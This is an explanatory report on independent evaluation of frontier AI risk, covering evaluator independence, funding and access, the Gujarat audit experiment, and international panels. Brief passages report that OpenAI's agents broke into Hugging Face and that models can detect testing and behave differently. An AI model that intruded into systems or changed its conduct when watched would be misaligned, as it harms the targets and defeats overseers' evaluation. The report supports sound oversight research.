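# Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI Risk Across Borders

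## What is independent evaluation of AI risk, and why should it cross borders?

In an independent evaluation of AI risk, people who are not employed by an AI system's makers test the system to find out what harm it could do. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluators ask, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or how well it can break into computer networks. The companies and laboratories that train the models (the developers) run many such tests before they release a product, and outside evaluators repeat, extend or challenge them. Some outsiders also want to examine the companies as well as their models. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on every frontier developer to let outsiders examine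 its training, deployment and oversight practices, along with any incident that causes significant harm.

Governments have so far worked together mainly on reviewing evidence about AI risk. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, world leaders commissioned a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members began a three-year term in February 2026. AI companies, a handful of non-profits and other firms, and national institutes do most of the testing.

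### Evaluation and assessment

An evaluation produces evidence that did not exist before. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI models can do without human help, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the finished model and a "railfree" version (the name suggests it lacked the usual guardrails). OpenAI also provided the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and replies to a questionnaire about risk. METR then ran the model on a suite of software tasks. This produced a new measurement, though METR acknowledged that the result depended heavily on its own choices in analysing the runs.

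Other forms of evaluation include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models; red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers to find weaknesses; and audits, in which a reviewer checks a model or a company against a standard.

An assessment is a panel's review and synthesis of existing research. The resolution that set up the UN Panel, UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and gives the Panel no testing role. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Panel reports results from other organisations (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to figures from the company Scale AI. The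 best result on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The Panel cites METR's work on task length to support its claim that capabilities are accelerating.

Even an entirely independent panel can see only what testers have published. If nobody has tested for a danger, or a developer has tested for it but not published the result, the panel can only note the gap. The UN Panel does this for biological and chemical misuse, saying that the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood. Any flaw in the underlying tests also carries over into the panel's synthesis.

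Agreement between panels is also weaker evidence than it seems. The UN Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for its claim that developers control most of the information about safety. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs that report and co-chairs the Panel. The evidence below suggests that the claim is right, but the two documents do not confirm it independently.

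People in the field use "assessment" and "evaluation" loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines "third party assessments" as evaluations of frontier models by outsiders, and journalists often call the testers "assessors". This work is evaluation in the sense above because it involves testing.

### Who does the work

Developers' own teams have the most access to unreleased models, the training data and the engineers who built the system, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

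Outside evaluators include non-profits such as METR and commercial firms such as Vals AI, which measures how well AI systems do specialised tasks. According to newmoney's *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*, a Greek business report, Vals AI grew from 8 employees to about 30 during 2025 and raised $40 million. Advocacy groups do related work by grading companies' practices. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

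AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, whatever their official names. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

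Academics develop test methods, study the models they can access and publish openly, though they often lack the money and computing power to study training as closely as company researchers do. International panels such as the UN Panel draw many of their members from universities and assess others' work.

### The information gap

A developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests. Outsiders know only what the developer discloses and what they can learn by using the product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an information asymmetry and describe several layers of it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

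Researchers have shown that filtering certain material out of the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats, so an outsider who cannot see the data lacks a useful clue about the model. Nobody outside the industry can rebuild a model to check a developer's account of it, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and on current trends the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so an outside evaluator who tests the public product may be testing an older model.

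Companies have respectable reasons for withholding some of this information. They protect trade secrets, and full disclosure could make a model easier to steal or attack. Secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and outsiders can't tell which they are seeing.

Section 2.1 of the UN Panel's report finds that the companies under evaluation largely design the methods of safety evaluation, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law. Companies therefore have much of the control over which dangers the tests can detect and which results anyone else sees. Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they promise to restrict a model, without standardised evaluation or external verification. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft,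 where rigorous third-party testing is normal, and concludes that assurance about AI depends largely on "developer goodwill". It does not estimate how many tests companies design or withhold, and such a count would be hard to produce because undisclosed tests leave no public record.

Two cases fit the Panel's description. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said of outside testing of its o3 model that it reports testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before it appeared. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post. The requirement does not prove that the post was distorted, but readers cannot tell what an unreviewed version would have contained.

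Access has widened since then. In November 2026, after its own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that what evaluators may see depends on the evaluation, but can include source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may interview. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but it takes some of its details from the announcements of the agreements. Apollo's announcement, for example, says that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property.

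Some models can be evaluated without such negotiation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's past evaluations, most of them partnerships with a developer. The June 2025 entry for the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen reads "No company involvement". Both developers have released models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download, which is presumably why METR could proceed alone.

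Giving outside evaluators all the information developers have would not settle how risky a model is, because developers do not fully understand their models either. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot determine why a model gave a particular output, and that no one can yet offer robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Full access would still help outsiders, because they would know what the developer is uncertain about instead of having to guess.

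### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." AI capabilities change from month to month, evidence about their dangers arrives slowly, and major legislation takes years. A government that acts early on weak evidence may entrench a rule that does not work, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent harm.

Rules can become outdated as technology changes. Some existing rules require closer scrutiny of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This was reasonable when the rules were written, but developers have since learned to improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and a threshold on training computation misses that. Waiting can also be a mistake. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so a test that finds a dangerous ability a year later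 comes too late to control who has the model.

Several developers faced the dilemma in 2025, when their tests before release could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The developers had no proof of danger either, and they released the models with additional safeguards rather than withholding them. Whether that was the right balance is disputable, and a government without its own evaluators would have had to rely on the companies' account of the evidence.

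This is partly true of regulating anything new, but with AI the speed is unusual, and so is the degree to which the regulated companies produce the evidence. Their role in producing it can change. How long a government waits for evidence depends partly on who may test a model and whether they may start before its release, so early outside testing shortens the wait. Assessment, by contrast, is designed to come late. The UN Panel reports once a year, with thematic briefs in between, and its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027.

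### Across borders or at home

Nearly all countries use frontier models that only a few countries build. The UN Panel counts 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, while over a billion people use conversational AI every week. A model trained in California can cause harm in Nairobi, and most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to examine it. Unless they share in international evaluation, they have to rely on the developer or the developer's government.

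Cross-border evaluation also finds dangers that a purely American or Chinese programme would probably not look for. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. The Panel cites machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also suggests that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages, which safeguards built for other markets may not cover.

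Working across borders also saves money and specialists' time. Good tests are expensive to build, and they become less useful as models improve or memorise the answers. If ten institutes each build the same test of hacking ability, nine of them have used scarce specialists to repeat work already done abroad. Some repetition is useful, because a second team repeating a test can catch mistakes, but it wastes effort when nobody plans it or compares the results.

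The last argument is that governments may not trust each other's findings. If an American government institute reports that a Chinese model is dangerous, officials in Beijing may read the finding as trade policy, and American officials may read a Chinese report the same way. Governments have an interest in their own industries, and Bengio and colleagues note that countries may face a trade-off between advancing domestic AI and adopting safety measures that slow it. The need for evaluation also spans blocs. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, the three companies with failing grades were xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe.

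The first argument for keeping the work national is secrecy. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon may require classified knowledge, and detailed results can guide attackers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", with voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, so it is unclear what the government will do in those 30 days. The UN Panel could not take on military questions even if states trusted it with them, because its founding resolution limits it to the non-military domain.

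National bodies can also move faster. An institute can sign an agreement with a company in its own country without waiting for other governments, while international coordination can require long negotiations among states with different priorities. International coordination can also make it harder for countries to try different rules and learn from the results.

Accountability is the objection with the most political force. Voters can remove a government whose safety institute fails them, but they have no such power over an international panel. The United States opposed the UN Panel on roughly these grounds. Inquirer quotes the US representative as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", which the representative thought authoritarian regimes might influence.

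That objection is stronger against common rules than against common evidence. The UN Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and a shared test result leaves each government free to decide how to respond. Whoever chooses the tests does gain some influence, because those choices shape which dangers governments take seriously, and a state that distrusts them has a legitimate complaint. Secrecy is a good reason to keep weapons-related testing within a government or a small circle of allies, but a much weaker reason to withhold a finding that a model misleads patients when it answers in Tigrinya.

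## What makes an evaluator independent, and does dependence bias findings?

An evaluator is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in its findings can influence them. Most outside evaluators are only partly independent. METR, for example, decided for itself how to analyse its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol but needed OpenAI's approval to publish the results. Six narrower questions therefore help in judging independence: who pays the evaluator, who selects it, who controls its access to the model, who can edit or block its report, who might employ its staff next, and who decides what it studies. Readers can often check each answer separately, and an evaluator may do well on some questions and badly on others.

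### How dependence can bend a finding without a lie

Funding can bias a whole field without changing any scientist's views. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest scientists whose views and methods already suit it, then leaves them alone. Those scientists publish more and rise to senior posts, so their views gain weight in the literature. The pressure on a single evaluator is more direct, because a firm that depends on repeat contracts has a reason to settle doubtful cases in the client's favour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that payment never depend on an audit's results, and that auditors stop relying directly on money from the companies they audit before the sector grows much larger.

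A company that selects its own evaluator can get a lenient report without asking for one, by hiring an evaluator who has been lenient before. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that auditors chosen by the companies they audit profit from a reputation for leniency. A lenient evaluator may be sincere. Some experts think that a model counts as safe until someone demonstrates harm, and a developer can choose to hire those experts.

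Developers' control of access has a similar effect. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. An evaluator that will need access to a developer's next model has a reason to word its report on the current one gently. A developer can also give an evaluator so little time or information that the evaluator truthfully reports finding nothing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding what they need.

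A company's right to approve publication can mislead the public even if the company never changes a sentence. If it commissions ten evaluations and releases only the seven reassuring ones, the public gets a false overall picture even though every published report is true. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose researchers have published findings that Facebook helps people grieve, improves longevity and increases voter turnout. Each finding may be correct, but Meta has no obligation to publish what its staff learn about harm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that developers may need to review a report for sensitive information, but warns that strict review terms can delay disclosure or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. It recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control.

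The influence of possible future employment is harder to see. Developers would like to hire most of the people who can evaluate a frontier model, and an evaluator who hopes for such a job may drop a borderline criticism without thinking of it as a favour. Owning shares can have the same effect, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it.

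Funders may influence findings most by choosing which questions to study, since they do so before any evidence exists. American tobacco companies set up a research council that by 1986 had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that much of the work was good, but that most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. An AI developer could similarly commission a thorough study of one danger and none of another.

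Small choices of method can also affect findings. In one internal study of well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as real if chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 10% of the time. Meta's joint studies with academics of possible harm in the 2020 US election used a stricter test, which corrected for the number of outcomes examined. One of them found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump after people withdrew from the platform. That result passed the conventional test (p = 0.015) but failed the corrected one (p = 0.076), so it did not count as an effect. Both standards are defensible. Bak-Coleman and colleagues partly recognise this, since they object to using the looser standard for benefits and the stricter one for harms.

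### The Gujarat experiment

All of this is plausible, but it doesn't show how much dependence changes findings in practice. The strongest causal evidence comes from factory pollution in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, people at the regulator, the audit firms and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable.

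The researchers and the regulator tested an alternative on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors drew their pay from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees, roughly $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
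- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

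Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while 59% of the independent readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the independent readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

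Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The firms were therefore responding to their incentives, and the result can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This result is less secure than the first because it depends heavily on a few very high readings under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a record of violations. The share of readings within the legal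 limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The Gujarat experiment cannot show which part of the package worked, or that central funding alone makes evaluators honest, because every plant under the new rules got random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-checking together, with accuracy pay added for all of them in the second year. Reported pollution did jump when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checking would do less if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

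Applying the result to AI also requires care. Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers, so the experiment shows that dependence can produce outright falsehood but tells us little about the subtler pressures described above. Pollution has a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement, whereas two competent AI evaluators can honestly get different results from the same model because they set it different tasks. A second team could still rerun the first team's tests if the developer gave it access. The most transferable finding may be that nearly three in ten readings under the old system were falsely reported as within the legal limit, even though Gujarat already rotated auditors and threatened to strike them off.

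### Sponsorship in medicine

Medicine has far more studies of sponsorship than any other field, though none with Gujarat's design. The 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pooled 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Lundh and colleagues published it through Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

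Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence for the first result as moderate in quality and the evidence for the second as low. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to support a useful conclusion.

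Two of the smaller results bear on AI evaluation. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83), so a study can give a slanted summary of sound numbers. The usual quality checks also did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation and better on blinding, which means keeping the people involved from knowing who receives the treatment. A reader who checks only whether a test followed good procedure could miss this kind of bias.

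The review shows only a correlation between sponsorship and favourable results, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. A company may pay for a large trial only when it already has good reason to expect success, while public funders test less promising treatments. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even without bias. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, and they may be right, but this comparison can't show that sponsorship is the cause.

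The same caution applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, in which 92% of trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials funded jointly by companies and others. Shared funding may restrain a sponsor, or companies may share the cost of trials they are less sure about.

There is less evidence of this kind about assessment panels. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compared reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews that received money from the sweetener industry favoured the industry, compared with one of 23 with no declared industry sponsor. Four reviews are far too few to measure an effect, but the results suggest that weighing other people's studies leaves plenty of room for judgement, and so for bias.

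### Company money in AI research

No comparable experiment on AI evaluators appears to exist. Most of the AI research on this question counts financial ties, which does not show that the ties change findings.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked into the funding and job histories of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose research funding they could trace, 77 (52%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. When they also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, 84% of professors with known histories had ties to such a company. Of the 33 professors with known histories who had published on the ethics of AI, 32 had such ties.

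These data have large gaps. The 52% figure is too high if professors with no company money have nothing to list on their websites, and as a share of all 267 professors the figure is 29%. The four universities are also among the richest in the field and may not resemble the rest. Above all, the study did not test whether professors with ties reach different conclusions from those without. Abdalla and Abdalla say that they cannot prove any intent to influence academia, and that they chose the comparison with tobacco partly to provoke a gut reaction in colleagues who saw no problem. They also point out that Google itself treated funding as a reason to distrust research when it dismissed work by a group critical of the company on the ground that Oracle, a rival, funded the group.

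Later work has measured effects on the literature, but still not on its accuracy. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations and have more insular citation patterns. The additional citations are a sign of influence, but a widely cited paper may be correct. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examined which AI models scientists use. Public funding was associated with a rate of work on models with downloadable weights that was about five percentage points higher, but funding explained very little of the overall variation. The year and field of research explained much more.

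*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of company ties. It concerns social media, but three of the four companies it covers, Google, Microsoft and Meta, also develop AI. Among 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, about 49% had an author with a recent tie to one of the companies through funding, collaboration or employment. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms behave. Of the studies in this group, this preprint comes closest to showing that company money changes which questions scientists study, but it doesn't establish whether the money redirected scientists or went to people who already preferred to study users.

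### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark, and kept its problems unpublished so that developers could not train models on them. OpenAI soon reported that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, against a previous best of 2.0%. After that report, Epoch publicly revealed for the first time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and this became a scandal in January 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays a claim from the web forum LessWrong that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about the funding.

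Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the questions and answers, except that it would not receive the answers to 50 problems Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for this before the November announcement, and OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting o3.

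Epoch's explanations of what it could disclose do not quite match. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that the contract had barred it from naming its funder and that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Epoch's later statement says that nothing in the agreement prevented it from telling the contributing mathematicians that "an AI company" was sponsoring their work. Both can be true if Epoch was free to mention a sponsor without naming it, in which case Epoch chose not to tell the mathematicians.

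The dispute shows that OpenAI owned most of the test its model was taking, could see the answers, and could decide when the public learned of this. For some weeks, readers had no way of knowing that they should treat the score with caution. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The Decoder reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the reported score but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the withheld problems. Epoch says that it approached several possible funders and that a benchmark of this quality takes substantial resources, so FrontierMath might not exist without OpenAI. The UN Panel now cites FrontierMath scores, so the terms on which a small organisation accepted a company's money now matter to an international assessment.

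### What independence costs in expertise

The best argument against excluding everyone with a tie to a developer is that insiders know the most. They have trained large models and seen them fail, and they know where a company would keep records of the failures. In other industries, too, companies have often been the first to learn of a harm. Asbestos firms noticed lung disease among their own workers, and in the late 1970s Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately. Experience outside the companies is scarce. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that researchers with six or more social media papers in leading journals almost always had a company tie. A social media panel that excluded them would lose most of that field's best-known authors.

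Excluding evaluators by rotation also has a drawback. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that new evaluators have to learn each developer's systems from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

People who want to keep insiders involved usually propose disclosure first. It is easy to do, and it lets readers discount a finding. But it relies on people to report their own ties, and they often don't. In the social media study, 49% of the articles had a company tie, but readers could identify one in only 20% of all the articles. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' own rules covered. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that an article calling for AI policy to rest on evidence did not disclose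 the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. Even when authors disclose their ties, readers have to guess how much to adjust for them, and in which direction.

Recusal goes further by removing a person from decisions that involve their interests. It works when the interest is narrow and someone else is competent to step in. Journals expect editors to recuse themselves from their collaborators' papers, yet 11% of the papers handled by editors with company ties came from the editors' own recent co-authors. Abdalla and Abdalla think both measures are too weak and favour "sequestration", which means ending or severely limiting financial relationships between researchers and the industry.

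Mixed teams are a compromise, and probably the most workable one while experts are few. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company under audit, while other members of the team may own some if they disclose them. A former employee could then explain how a training system works without deciding whether it is safe. This depends on the lead knowing enough to overrule the insider. It is also unclear how much of the insiders' advantage comes from skill and how much from the access companies have given them. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that legislation could force companies to open their systems to unaffiliated academics. To the extent that insiders are valuable for their access, such a law would greatly reduce what an audit loses by excluding them.

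### Governments and donors as interested parties

Public or charitable money does not guarantee independence. A government that runs an AI safety institute pays the staff, appoints the director, chooses the priorities and can classify the results. It may also want its country's AI companies to beat foreign competitors. A government institute can also depend on companies. CAISI gets early access through agreements with developers, who could presumably become less helpful after a harsh report. Companies can also exert influence through public funders. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that two tobacco companies worked with elected politicians to deny public money to Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed the industry.

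International bodies have the same difficulty. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles it. Governments help define its questions and approve its summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Governments therefore hold two of the six powers on the list above, in return for taking the results seriously. Diplomats negotiating the UN's AI panel readily agreed to protect it from technology companies, but they fought over how much influence governments should have. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at technology companies. Oweke adds that governments also wanted the panel protected from UN agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and donors' money.

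Philanthropic donors attract less suspicion, perhaps because they have nothing to sell. Some evaluators depend heavily on one of them. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and grants from that donor since June 2022 total about $48 million. The next donor on the page, the Survival & Flourishing Fund, gave $451,000 in the same month. The list is not evidence that anyone has steered Epoch's findings, and Epoch handled disclosure better here than it did with FrontierMath. But donors can have the same effect as industrial selection through their choice of whom to fund. Those who fear an AI catastrophe will tend to fund people who expect to find signs of one, and more skeptical donors will fund different people. Donors may also have company backgrounds. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which academic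 AI ethicists his private foundation should support.

The medical studies cannot settle whether government or charitable funding biases results, because they treat research without industry sponsorship as the neutral standard. If that funding also biases findings, a comparison with industry-sponsored research cannot separate its effect from industry's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and calls for research on when they sway evaluators. In the meantime, it would help if evaluators with different kinds of funders tested the same model. They could still all make the same error, but pressure from a common funder would be a less likely cause.

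## Who can pay for evaluation without steering it?

Whoever pays for an evaluation can usually also choose the evaluator and withdraw the funding. A law or contract can remove both powers, but most current arrangements leave the payer with at least one.

### Where the money comes from now

Britain's AI Security Institute has a settled budget for the rest of the decade. DSIT, the government department that runs it, planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million (about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound) for each of the four years after that. Because the yearly sum stays flat, inflation will reduce its value. The budget also pays for more than testing. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute as a directorate of the department that also does research and develops ways to reduce risk.

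CAISI, its American counterpart, has far less. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), at least $55 million for work on AI. Of that, CAISI, which tests frontier models, gets "up to $10,000,000", according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Members of Congress also give a figure of $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), while NIST (2026) counts $11 million. The Trump administration has asked for $28 million in 2027. NIST's stated reasons for the increase include the global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

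The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Figures for its staff are easier to find than figures for its budget. Before its full powers took effect in August 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The trade publication Forkast now puts the total at about 165. Pour Demain, a think tank, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people by 2030. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* makes clear that Pour Demain wanted those 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone, whereas the 165 cover everything the Office does.

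Governments also give grants to outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the UK institute's £5 million scheme, which awards up to £200,000 per project. In July 2025 the institute launched a larger scheme, the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The project's backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, so a grant from a government institute can include a developer's money.

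The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million in initial funding from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. A single donor can match that sum. Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI since 2022 average about $11 million a year, which is as much as CAISI gets.

| Payer | Yearly sum | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can withdraw the money |
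|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, for the AI Security Institute | £60 million (about $80 million) until 2029/30 | Ministers, whose department runs the institute | Ministers, at a spending review |
| US government, for CAISI | $10–11 million in 2026; request for $28 million in 2027 | The Department of Commerce | Congress, every year |
| European Union, for the AI Office | About 165 staff, for all its work | The European Commission | The EU institutions that agree the budget |
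| UK grant schemes | £5 million (Challenge Fund) and £15 million at launch (Alignment Project), both totals | The UK institute | The institute and its co-funders |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million at launch, a total | The fund's managers | Member companies and donors |
| Coefficient Giving, for Epoch AI | About $11 million on average | The donor | The donor |
| A developer that hires its own auditor | Varies by private contract | The developer | The developer |

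### Audits that the audited company buys

New laws and promises in the United States rely on the arrangement in the last row. Illinois acted first, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar safety laws in California and New York do not require an independent audit. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

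The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. The developer chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.

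These limits remove the crudest incentives, but auditors can still hope for a repeat contract. The law sets no minimum contract term, so a developer can drop an auditor after one critical report. Its civil penalties apply to developers, not to auditors who sign a false report.

The audit is also limited to checking whether the developer has met the law's requirements. The main requirement is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes that framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance at a company whose thresholds are far too high. The law does not require the auditor to test a model.

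The law is stronger on publication. A developer must post the report of each audit the law requires on its website within 30 days, so it can't choose which of them to publish. The report must name the audit staff and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must explain the redactions.

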